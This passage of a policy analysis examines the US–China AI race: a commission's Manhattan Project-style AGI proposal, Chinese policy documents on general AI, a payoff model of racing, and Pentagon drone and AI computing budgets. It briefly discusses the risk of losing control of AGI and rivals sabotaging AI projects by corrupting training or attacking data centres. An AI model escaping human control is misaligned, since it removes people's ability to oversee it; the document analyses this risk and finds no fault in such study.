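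Under the proposal, Congress would fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in the American system for defence orders. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before any others. If a factory makes 100 transformers a month and a DX-rated data centre needs 80, other customers have to share the remaining 20.

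The commission did not propose a funding amount, and Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that it gave no specific investment strategies either.

### The commission's evidence about China

The supporting chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), argues that the country that leads in certain technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour. It describes China's subsidies and 2017 AI plan, and the PLA's interest in using AI for surveillance and targeting.

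However, most of their evidence on AI described China as behind. They judged that the United States led in chips, computing power and models, and that China was having "mixed success". They cited engineers who put Chinese companies at least a year behind, and Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, who said two years. They also thought censorship might hold Chinese models back, since developers had to give regulators at least 5,000 questions that their models would refuse to answer. They mentioned AGI only in the recommendation, not in the pages on China's AI policy.

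One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Another, Michael Kuiken, gave a more careful argument to Axios (2025). He thought Americans should assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than expected. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government.

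Kuiken's argument does not depend on proof of a Chinese programme. Its weakness is that no evidence could count against it, because he would also expect to see no signs from China before a surprise. He was partly right about surprises. Two months after the recommendation, DeepSeek released a model much closer to the American ones than the commission's sources had suggested. But the release showed what a Chinese company could do and revealed little about what the Chinese government wanted.

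### What "general AI" means in Chinese documents

The Chinese term usually translated as AGI is 通用人工智能, literally "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Luong (2026) explains in *Two Loops* that Chinese documents use the term for broadly capable AI, whether or not it matches human intelligence. A chatbot that can translate, write software and answer medical questions could count as an early form.

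Chinese leaders have used the term sparingly, as these examples from 2017 to 2026 show:

| Date | Document or event | What it contained on general AI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council's AI plan | Theory and mathematical models for general AI, as a research topic |
| October 2018 | Xi Jinping's speech to the Politburo | A call to explore the "uncharted zones" of AI, without the term |
| Spring 2023 | Politburo meeting | First use of the term by the top leaders, who stressed developing general AI |
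| May 2023 | Beijing city government's measures | A promise to explore new paths to general AI |
| August 2025 | State Council's "AI+" plan | Goals up to 2035 for using AI in industry, science and government |
| March 2026 | Five-year plan | A call to "explore" ways of developing general AI |
| March 2026 | Government's annual work report | No mention |

Specialists translate the five-year plan's line on general AI differently. In DigiChina's forum, Paul Triolo writes that the plan calls on China to "explore" the development of artificial general intelligence, while Johanna Costigan translates the goal as "general-purpose AI". Costigan thinks the word "pathways" in the same line suggests a long-term aim. She adds that the government left general AI out of its plan for the current year.

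### Is Beijing racing for it?

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) makes the fullest case that Beijing is pursuing AGI. Johnson argues that Beijing wants both AGI and widespread use of ordinary AI, and sees each as helping the other. Widespread use brings money and political support, while breakthroughs free China from foreign technology. As evidence he cites the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city and national ministries have backed since 2020 to work on agents with core human mental abilities. In April 2025 Shanghai also began a programme covering five branches of general AI, and Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI.

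Some of Johnson's evidence is weaker because the documents do not use the term "AGI", as he concedes about the 2018 speech. He also treats a June 2025 meeting on putting "general large models" into factories as a sign that AGI had entered national industrial policy. Such models already power chatbots, and a government could want them in factories without expecting them to outthink people.

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents a debate from early 2025 between a believer in the AI race and a sceptic, and concludes that the sceptic has the better case. A few months after the 2023 Politburo meeting, the Communist Party's newspaper described general AI as systems that can do many tasks and said it was still in its early stages. When the industry ministry offered money for AGI, it listed it alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects it described aimed for data centres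 with 1,024 AI chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

The believer's best evidence in that debate is about companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says "Our destination is AGI", and Alibaba's chief executive calls AGI the company's ultimate goal. The believer also cites the 1 trillion yuan that the Bank of China promised for AI over five years. But this sum includes loans, bonds, insurance and leasing, and it also covers robotics, new materials and biological manufacturing, so it doesn't measure state spending or work on AGI.

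Part of the sceptic's case is now out of date. By July 2026 a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips was running, and Beijing was planning a national computing network. ChinaTalk had named concentrating resources as one possible sign of a change of course. However, the same machines can run translation software and factory robots.

The Chinese government also guards its leading AI developers more closely than ordinary software firms. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) cites reports that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports because they knew things that could be state secrets, and that officials screened the company's potential investors. Yet it describes the AI+ policy of that time as a rallying cry for using AI throughout the economy. The main targets in the State Council's detailed AI+ plan, published the next month, were for adoption: more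 than 70% use of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030.

The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) argues that American companies are racing one another and use "the spectre of Chinese AGI" as a justification. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that the United States is obsessed with AGI, while China has a wider set of aims.

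In March 2026, sixteen months after the recommendation, the commission's own policy analyst, Luong, described China as trying to win through the widespread use and constant improvement of AI rather than "a single breakthrough model". Cheap open models spread through factories, where they produce data that companies can use to improve the next models. If Luong is right, the United States could build AGI first and still fall behind in manufacturing and robotics. Luong leaves open whether Beijing prefers this approach or adopted it because it lacks chips.

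The documents show that the Chinese government funds research on general AI and is happy for companies to pursue it, but they do not show a crash programme, in 2024 or since. A secret programme is possible, but a large one would have to take chips from companies that already cannot get enough, and foreigners would have a fair chance of noticing. Beijing also has political reasons for caution. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that China resists a form of AGI that trains itself beyond human control, and that human control in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies.

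### Could the claim of a race start one?

Critics worried that the recommendation would push China into the race it described. Whether this fear is reasonable depends on what each side expects to gain, as an invented example can show. Each government either races or holds back. In each pair of numbers, America's result comes first, and higher is better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
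| America holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| America races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Beijing thinks there is a probability q that Washington will hold back. Beijing's expected payoff is 4q if it holds back and 3q + (1 − q), or 2q + 1, if it races. Holding back is better only if q is above one half. An American call for a race that lowered Beijing's estimate from 70% to 40% would therefore make racing its better choice, even though neither government had changed its aims.

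Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner gains lasting power over the loser. Racing then brings 4q + 1, which is always more than the 4q from not racing, so both governments race whatever each expects the other to do. Talk of a race does no harm here, because they would race anyway. People who expect AGI to give one country permanent dominance tend to think this second case is the real one, while their critics think it is the first.

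There is little sign so far that the recommendation changed Chinese policy. The five-year plan that followed it still referred only to exploring general AI. Beijing tightened its control of DeepSeek in early 2025, but the company's sudden success is a simpler explanation. Transformer argues that the idea of a race has already done damage by distorting debates about AI rules in both countries and making cooperation harder.

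The Manhattan Project itself began after scientists, fearing that Germany might build an atomic bomb first, urged the American government to act. In late 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were far behind. The project continued, and the United States used the bombs against Japan.

### Would rivals sabotage the programme?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that an American AGI project would provoke attacks. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which supplied data and software to AI developers and the Pentagon. Schmidt had earlier chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, so he was not opposed to competing with China.

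Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reason that if a country came close to building AI far more capable than people, its rivals would fear that it might use the AI to dominate them, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Those rivals would have a strong motive to stop the project before it succeeded. They could plant spies, corrupt the software during training, cut off a data centre's electricity or, as a last resort, bomb it. The three writers call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They doubt that China would quietly accept a programme meant to give the United States lasting superiority, and they point out that satellites could easily find a giant computing complex in the desert.

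The threat of sabotage works as a deterrent only if rivals can tell when a project has become dangerous. Satellites can measure a data centre's cooling equipment but cannot show whether researchers inside have found a better training method. Developers can also spread training over several sites. Bombing a data centre in the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power, so Washington might not believe the threat.

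It is also unclear how much government funding would add to the danger. Private data centres are already as large and visible as the complex the three writers describe, and a rival that feared AGI would have reason to sabotage them too. A government programme would mainly add a public statement of intent, and a rival might tolerate a company selling chatbots for longer than a defence project officially meant to win a race.

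### Companies that cite China

American AI companies would have received the contracts the commission proposed, and several of them have used the Chinese threat to ask for other favours. In a March 2025 letter to the White House science office, OpenAI wrote that China was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and asked for relief from state AI laws and for the right to train models on copyrighted works. OpenAI warned that the race was effectively over if Chinese developers could use such works freely and American ones could not.

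Helberg, one of the commissioners, was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the American armed forces. This tie does not show that any company wrote the recommendation, and the other eleven commissioners also voted for it.

A company's warning about China can be true even if the company profits from it, so a better test is whether the threat justifies the policy it wants. Competition with China is a reasonable argument for building power lines faster, since data centres need electricity, but a much weaker one for cancelling a state's rules on chatbots for children. Companies also cite China to support opposite policies, with some AI developers arguing for tight limits on chip exports and Nvidia arguing for selling more.

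### The risk of waiting

Supporters of the project can accept many of these objections and still want to go ahead. If the first country to build AGI could use it to invent weapons, break into enemy networks and build even better AI, a rival that started a year late might never catch up. Spending money on an unnecessary project would then be a small mistake compared with losing the race to AGI.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin questions the premise that the winner of the race gains a permanent advantage, and warns that a strategy built on it could do more harm than the threat itself. The history of the atomic bomb supports this doubt. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949 with the help of spies inside the Manhattan Project. That four-year lead did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union. The American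 lead in AI models is now only a few months, though even a short lead could become decisive if AI greatly sped up its own development.

Even if speed is vital, the government does not necessarily have to pay for it. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or somewhat more than $30 billion at today's prices. In 2026 the leading American technology companies planned to spend that much on AI in under three weeks. In 1942 no company was going to build an atomic bomb on its own, but several companies are now trying to build AGI with their own money. A government programme could still protect their work from spies or make sure that the armed forces got the results first, but these aims are narrower than the commission's and would cost much less.

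### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. It contains more than 90 measures but no crash programme for AGI. Officials promised faster permits for data centres, fewer regulations and help for companies selling American AI to allies. Martin Chorzempa told DigiChina that the American and Chinese plans differ most on the role of the state, because Washington wants to remove barriers while Beijing wants the government to take a more active part.

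Two measures resemble earlier requests. The Pentagon was to seek agreements giving it priority access to companies' computing power in a national emergency, a much weaker version of the DX rating. Federal agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend money, which partly gave OpenAI what it had wanted. The plan itself provided no money.

### The Genesis Mission and its budget

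In an executive order of 24 November 2025, President Trump directed the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", from which the department partly grew. The department would combine the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories and use them to train AI for research on subjects such as nuclear energy, new materials and biotechnology. The mission's aim was to speed up science, and the order did not direct the department to build AGI.

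The order made the work depend on money that Congress had already approved or might approve later. The reconciliation law of July 2025 had given the department $150 million for AI models for science. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million of investments in the mission, and in March 2026 it invited researchers to apply for another $293 million. The December figure may include part of the $150 million, so adding all three could count some money twice.

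The two announcements total about $613 million, roughly 2% of what the Manhattan Project cost in today's prices. The large technology companies planned to spend that much on AI about every seven and a half hours in 2026. The total slightly understates the department's resources because it leaves out supercomputers the laboratories already owned. But a Chinese analyst who judged the Genesis Mission by its comparison with the atomic bomb would greatly overestimate it, much as Americans overestimated China's 2017 plan.

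On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The name recalls the commission's ambitions, but a task force can coordinate agencies without building anything. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests the government was at least as interested in understanding advanced AI as in building it.

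### Talking to Beijing

Before the commission made its proposal, the United States and China had tried holding talks on AI. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to them in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Singer and Sheehan report that Washington sent technical experts to discuss safety, while the Chinese side sent mostly diplomats with other priorities, and the talks stalled.

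The commission was critical of this diplomacy. It noted in its chapter on emerging technologies that China had not publicly answered an American appeal to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Biden and Xi affirmed that principle at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024. The commission had finished its research in October, and it published its call for a race three days after the meeting.

Talks resumed under Trump. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) expected in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that AI might come up at a summit with Xi planned for 24 September. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after the summit, Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents.

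The channel could help with the danger that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described. Large data centres sometimes catch fire or lose power, and training runs fail for ordinary reasons. A government that expects sabotage may blame its rival for such an accident, and a direct line lets it ask before it retaliates.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, neither government put that agreement in a written statement.

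Even a written promise would be hard to check, because an officer is involved in the decision whether he approves a computer's list of targets in ten seconds or studies it for an hour. Neither government has promised to limit how capable its AI becomes or how much computing power it builds. In the invented example above, talks can make restraint the better choice only if they persuade each side that the other will probably hold back. An unwritten agreement about military decisions gives each side little reason to believe the other will hold back on AGI.

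## The Pentagon's drone programmes, from Replicator to the 2027 budget

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that develops and buys drones. The group had received $225.9 million the year before. All but $1 billion of the request depended on a special spending bill that Congress had not passed by late November. The largest amount for the group in any of the regular spending bills was about $4 billion. The group had taken over the work of Replicator, an earlier programme under which the Pentagon promised thousands of drones by August 2025 but delivered hundreds.

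### Replicator

Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator on 28 August 2023. She argued that China's biggest advantage was having more ships, missiles and people. The United States would answer with "attritable" drones, which are cheap enough for commanders to accept losing them. Hicks promised several thousand within 18 to 24 months, for use in the air, at sea and on land.

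Taiwan was the most likely place to use the drones. In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" that would delay a Chinese invasion for a month while other forces arrived.

Replicator was cheap by Pentagon standards. It received about $500 million in fiscal 2024, much of it moved from other programmes, and the Pentagon asked for a similar sum for 2025. If the combined $1 billion had bought 3,000 drones, each would have cost about $333,000, compared with about $2.6 million for a Tomahawk cruise missile at the prices in the Pentagon's 2027 request.

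The first Replicator drones reached military units in May 2024. By the August 2025 deadline, the number delivered was reportedly in the hundreds. The Pentagon kept most of the models and quantities secret, partly to keep China uncertain, so outsiders cannot calculate the exact shortfall. Secrecy also makes it hard for foreign researchers to count the PLA's purchases.

The Wall Street Journal reported several causes in September 2025. Some of the drones were unreliable, and others were too expensive or too slow to build in large numbers. A few were still unfinished designs when the Pentagon chose them. Officials also struggled to find software that could coordinate drones from different companies to find and attack a target.

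The Pentagon started late on Replicator's software, choosing companies to write it only in November 2024, nine months before the deadline. DARPA had made a similar mistake with its self-driving vehicle in the 1980s.

Replicator's managers delivered hundreds of drones in two years, which was fast for the Pentagon, where it often takes several years just to put a new weapon into the budget. But Hicks had justified the programme by the need for large numbers of drones, and a few hundred would not last long in a war against China. Ukraine's factories delivered more than a million drones in 2024, although most were small ones that fly only a few kilometres.

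### A rise of 24,000%

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which the Pentagon set up in 2025, "essentially absorbed" Replicator, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, called the group a "pathfinder" that tests drones and control software with their makers. The army, navy and air force would run many of the resulting programmes.

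The request for 2027 was 242 times what the group received in 2026. About $1 billion of the request, or 1.8%, was in the ordinary budget, and that amount alone would have more than quadrupled the group's funding. The other $53.6 billion was in a $350 billion package that the Pentagon wanted Congress to pass through reconciliation.

The 24,000% figure is correct but exaggerates how much more the Pentagon wanted to spend on drones, because the group was new and small in 2026, when most drone money went through the services. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* reports that the Pentagon sought $16.5 billion for autonomous systems and defences against drones for 2026. For 2027, Hurst listed $53.6 billion for drones, autonomy and logistics, and $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as robotic combat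 aircraft. The total of $74.6 billion is about four and a half times the 2026 request. This comparison is rough because officials may not have counted the same things in both years.

The funding figures for the two years also cover different lengths of time. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) calls the $53.6 billion a "multi-year investment". If the Pentagon spread it evenly over four years, the group would have about $14.4 billion in 2027, including the money from the ordinary budget. That is 64 times its 2026 funding, about a quarter of the increase reported in headlines.

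By May, The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* had described the request as a bet the Pentagon had made, although Congress had not yet provided any of the money. American journalists had treated China's 2017 output target similarly. The error is easier to correct in the American case because the Pentagon publishes a line-by-line budget and Congress debates it in public.

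### Separating AI from drones

The $53.6 billion is part of a larger section of the reconciliation request called "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", worth $102.5 billion. The Department of War divides it as follows:

| Purpose | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Drones for use in the air, on land, at sea and under water | 16.9 |
| Defences against enemy drones | 14.4 |
| Logistics for autonomous forces | 13.5 |
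| Software that lets drones work together | 4.5 |
| Training, staff and exercises | 4.3 |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | 46.0 |
| AI-Enabled Deterrence | 2.4 |
| Pace Setting Projects | 0.5 |

The first five rows add up to the $53.6 billion, which the department calls "Drone Dominance". Less than a third of it would buy drones. A quarter would go to logistics, including leased sites, thousands of containers and commercial transport to move equipment without military ships or aircraft. Another 27% would protect more than 250 sites from enemy drones.

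All $53.6 billion appears in the Pentagon's accounts as research and development. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who oversees force planning, explained that the group would keep changing what it bought instead of ordering one model in bulk, and that the rules let it buy such items with research money. An analyst comparing American and Chinese research budgets would therefore count leased warehouses and finished drones as American research.

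Most of the AI money would buy computers. The department wants $46 billion for a shared system to replace the groups of AI chips that its offices have bought separately. The system would include large computing centres in the United States and abroad, smaller ones beside regional military headquarters, and computers in containers that troops could take into the field. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists $29.5 billion of the $46 billion as an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal".

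The $46 billion American request is close to the yearly average of the five-year, 2 trillion yuan computing plan that Chinese officials were reportedly considering. Unlike the Chinese plan, the request is openly military and covers one year. The large American technology companies planned to spend the same amount on AI every 23 days in 2026.

The department keeps the details of AI-Enabled Deterrence secret, saying only that the $2.4 billion would "accelerate disruptive capabilities". The Pace Setting Projects come from an AI strategy that the Pentagon released in January 2026. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, the strategy was meant to bring AI into the Pentagon's processes, planning and operations. The $500 million would help automate work in cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance.

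AI software (the last two items plus the software for coordinating drones) comes to $7.4 billion, or 7% of the section. Computing infrastructure makes up 45%, and the remaining 48% is for drones, defences against them, logistics and training. Some of the drones would contain AI, so these shares are approximate, but counting the whole $102.5 billion as AI spending would roughly double the real figure.

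DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon's budget documents also list $58.5 billion for AI and for a project to connect the services' command networks. That total probably includes the $48.9 billion in the last three rows of the table, so adding it to the $102.5 billion would count most of the AI money twice.

### What Congress did with the request

Hurst said the Pentagon sought the money through reconciliation because it could choose more freely when to commit the funds, because the increase was meant to happen only once, and because drone technology was changing too quickly for ordinary budgeting. Republicans could pass a reconciliation bill without Democratic votes only if almost all of their own members supported it, and Breaking Defense judged in April that the bill was unlikely to pass.

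In June two of the most senior Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee, Mitch McConnell and Susan Collins, doubted that a reconciliation bill with defence money would pass (Insinna, 2026, *'Not an option'*). In July Republicans discussed a much smaller package of $95 billion, including $73 billion for defence and intelligence (Yaffee, 2026, *Mike Rogers supports reconciliation package to fund the military*). If the drone group had kept the same share of this $73 billion as it had of the original $350 billion, it would have received about $11 billion.

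Republicans then lost their House majority in the November elections. The likely Democratic chair of the House Armed Services Committee was soon talking about a $1 trillion limit on defence spending, McDougall (2026) reported in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*. The old Congress could still act until January, but on 18 November the committee's Republican chairman, Mike Rogers, said at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that the full package would not happen (The Hill, *Top Republican says $350 billion defense reconciliation topline is ‘not gonna happen’*, 2026). Rogers himself had supported the smaller package in July and thought it did not go far enough.

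Rogers left open the possibility of a smaller bill, but said it would have to fill the gap in the defence budget left by operations in Venezuela and Iran, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Drone funding would then have to compete with the cost of those operations. Santaliz (2026) reported in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* that House Republicans also wanted matching spending cuts and had only 16 days left in session. Senate Republican leader John Thune still called reconciliation an "option" but preferred to seek a deal with Democrats.

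The Senate Appropriations Committee had meanwhile begun to rescue parts of the request. Its draft bill, summarised in *Defense, 2027*, would move nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the ordinary budget. That includes an "additional" $3 billion for the drone group. If this is on top of the $1 billion already in the ordinary request, the group would receive $4 billion. But the committee also spread its drone money across the services, so the group might control less than that.

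| Stage | Amount for the group | Compared with fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 funding | $225.9 million | 1 |
| Pentagon request for 2027, April | $54.6 billion | 242 times |
| House defence policy bill and House appropriators, June and July | $1 billion | 4.4 times |
| Senate appropriators' draft, November | $3 billion to $4 billion | 13 to 18 times |

The Senate draft would cut the Pentagon's request for the group by at least 93%, but still give it at least 13 times as much as the year before.

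Funding for AI computers probably fared worse than funding for drones. The Pentagon had put all $46 billion for the computers in the reconciliation package. In the Senate draft, munitions, missile defence, F-35 fighters and the drone group appear to take about $59 billion of the $69 billion that the committee moved. That leaves at most about $10 billion for everything else, including AI infrastructure.

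The total defence budget was also uncertain. On 23 November Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said Congress had run out of time for reconciliation and would probably settle on a total closer to $1 trillion than to the $1.45 trillion the Pentagon wanted (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*).

### A new command without its money

The Pentagon kept enlarging its drone organisation while the funding became less likely. In the spring it planned a "sub-unified" command for autonomous warfare within a larger headquarters. On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a full Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at a Marine Corps base in Virginia (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, one of the top headquarters that direct forces from all the services (Peniston,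 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*).

The command is due to start work in late 2027 and will focus on getting robotic and autonomous systems into use across the services, according to Trevithick's *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (2026). But its start-up money was also in the reconciliation request, as Myers noted in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (2026).

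In May, lawyers who advise defence contractors had argued that a permanent command would create lasting demand for drones, so the 2027 request was probably more than a one-time surge. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) also warned that most of the group's new money might never come. Hurst, however, had described the increase as a one-time addition. Either the lawyers or Hurst could be right, so a company would want a contract before building a drone factory.

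### The case for spending so much

Pentagon officials justified the request mainly by pointing to recent wars. Whitney told DefenseScoop that Ukraine had shown what large numbers of cheap drones could do, including drones that attack other drones. He said drones now changed within weeks, not the years the Pentagon was used to. An army that buys thousands of one model may find them obsolete once its enemy learns to jam them. The group can keep changing what it buys, which is meant to avoid this.

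In *Statement by Peter B. Hegseth, Secretary of War*, Hegseth (2026) told senators that China was carrying out a "historic military buildup" and that the United States had to be strong enough in the Pacific that an attack would not even be considered. He also wanted American industry to build new weapons factories instead of only adding shifts at the old ones. This matters for drones because the Chinese company DJI makes most of the world's small civilian drones, and drone makers elsewhere rely on China for many of their motors, batteries and other parts.

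Buying more drones can also make each one cheaper. In December 2025 the Pentagon began a smaller programme, also called Drone Dominance, to buy more than 300,000 small attack drones for about $1 billion, or around $3,300 each. Replicator was to spend roughly the same total on a few thousand drones. The two sets of drones are not directly comparable, because many of the cheaper ones can fly only a few kilometres and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Depending on the mix, the $16.9 billion could therefore buy anything from about 50,000 drones at $333,000 each to about five million at $3,300 each. Even 50,000 would be far more than the few thousand planned under Replicator.

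The request also shows that the Pentagon had learned from Replicator. About 42% of the Drone Dominance money was for logistics, shared software and training, which units need in order to fight with the drones they receive.

### Could the Pentagon absorb the money?

Almost a year after the reconciliation law of July 2025, the Pentagon had committed only half of the money the law gave it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. If the drone group committed its new money at the same pace, it would commit about $27 billion in the first year, about 119 times its 2026 budget. The group has never managed $1 billion, and it would have to find suppliers, sign contracts and check deliveries on that scale.

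The slow pace is partly deliberate, since Hurst gave freedom over timing as one reason for using reconciliation. Waiting also reduces the risk of buying bad drones. But the Senate appropriators objected to one-time money because companies build factories when they expect orders every year, and a single large payment gives them little reason to expect more. The committee argued that progress on drones, munitions and missile defence depended on "steady, predictable, and consistent funding increases".

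Appropriators have an interest in that argument, because they write the ordinary budget, while the armed services committees decide how defence money is divided in a reconciliation bill. Even so, Replicator's record supports their view. The Pentagon paid for the programme largely by moving money from year to year, and some suppliers could not produce in quantity when the orders came.

Officials also gave different accounts of what the money was for. Hurst said the whole $70 billion or more for drones and counter-drone systems would go into existing technology, while Whitney emphasised the group's ability to develop new capabilities. If Hurst was right, the Pentagon could have usable equipment fairly soon, but if much of the technology still had to be developed, the group could buy drones before they were ready, as Replicator did.

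Outsiders may have trouble finding out which it was. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon had been "tight-lipped" about the group's progress since 2025. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to limit the group's funds, and Hegseth's travel budget, until the Pentagon delivered overdue reports to Congress. The department also failed its ninth audit in November, meaning it could not fully account for the money it had.

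### Testing and production

Hegseth accepted that buying faster would mean more mistakes. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said. In other words, the Pentagon would rather waste some money than send troops to war with old equipment. The Council on Foreign Relations largely agreed that falling behind had become the greater danger, but warned that reforms would fail if they undermined the tests that show whether new weapons work.

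The trade-off depends on the consequences of failure. If one in five cheap attack drones crashes, a commander can send more, but sending more makes matters worse if the software coordinating hundreds of drones confuses friendly and enemy vehicles. Tests of a single drone will not reveal that software fault, so the Pentagon may have to spend what it saves on each drone on large exercises. The $4.3 billion for training and exercises could help, if Congress provides it.

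In May senators asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, how weapons would get from prototype to production. He gave the example of Castelion, a company developing a hypersonic missile that he said would cost less than $500,000, compared with about $50 million for existing ones. The Pentagon has said it would like to buy more than 12,000 of these missiles over five years. But it had offered only a two-year contract for at least 500 a year, which it would sign only after the missile passed its tests. It still needed permission and money from Congress to buy the larger number.

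### Rules for autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023, sets the Pentagon's rules for weapons that choose their own targets. It allows such weapons but requires designs that leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. For many of these weapons, senior officials must approve development and later deployment. That process works for a few large programmes but is harder for an office that wants to change its drones and their software every few weeks, because a new version may behave differently from the one that officials approved.

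Joni Ernst, who chaired the Senate hearing in May, told Michael that the directive "was not designed to contemplate" how quickly the Pentagon was now combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions. According to The Cipher Brief, Michael replied that it "absolutely needs updating". One of his examples was a planned interceptor in space that could hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch. A person could hardly examine each target in that time, but a computer that fires at a missile in flight is less likely to kill civilians than a drone searching a city. Michael wanted rules that distinguish between such levels of risk and are updated more often.

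Critics expect the rules on autonomous weapons mostly to loosen. The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon's Bet on Autonomous Warfare*, an opinion article, notes that the United States was one of a minority of countries that declined to support an international resolution on such weapons. Supporters of the resolution fear that removing people from decisions would make wars easier to start and harder to control. The United States objected that China and Russia were developing the weapons anyway. If each government reasons this way, their rules will all become as loose as those of the least cautious government.

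AI companies can also limit what the money buys. Michael told the senators that the contract terms of Anthropic, an AI developer, barred some uses the Pentagon wanted, including battlefield management and weapons development. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk and told the armed services to stop using its models. Michael said Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had accepted terms allowing any lawful use. The White House then overruled the Pentagon on Anthropic's contract with the National Security Agency. Government-owned computing centres would not settle such disputes, because the government would still need companies to supply the best models.

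### How China read the programmes

In June 2024 China's defence ministry responded to Paparo's "hellscape" remark about the plan to use drones around Taiwan by warning that people who wanted to turn someone else's homeland into hell should be ready to burn there themselves. The ministry was responding to a stated intention, so its warning is weak evidence of how many drones it thought Replicator would deliver.

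There is little public evidence of how Chinese officials, military media or scholars read the 2027 drone request in particular. State media had already told Chinese readers that much of the American military budget was aimed at China, and Hegseth's testimony would not change their minds, since he named deterring China as one of the two main tasks of American forces. He also told senators that the United States did not want to dominate China and that relations were better than they had been for years, but Chinese officials had to weigh those assurances against a programme called Drone Dominance.

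The PLA's analysts presumably study the American budget closely, but their assessments are secret. If they assumed the group would receive the full $54.6 billion requested, they would overstate its 2027 funding about fourteenfold under the Senate draft and fifty-fivefold under the House version. A cautious planner might still use the full figure, since Congress could revive the request in a later year and Chinese weapons ordered in 2026 may not be ready until the 2030s. Dismissing the request after Rogers's remark would also be a mistake, because the group would grow at least fourfold under any of the bills then before Congress.

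## How soon a shift in the balance of power could be seen

The balance of power between two countries is their relative ability to win a war, or to get their way because the other expects to lose one. The AI spending that governments approved in 2026 could have some effects by the end of 2027, mostly in office work and cyber operations. Weapons that depend on new data centres will probably not reach trained units until around 2030 or later. Most scholars who study how armies adopt technology expect change to be this slow, but some AI forecasters think one country could gain a decisive lead within a year or two.

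### What happened with electricity

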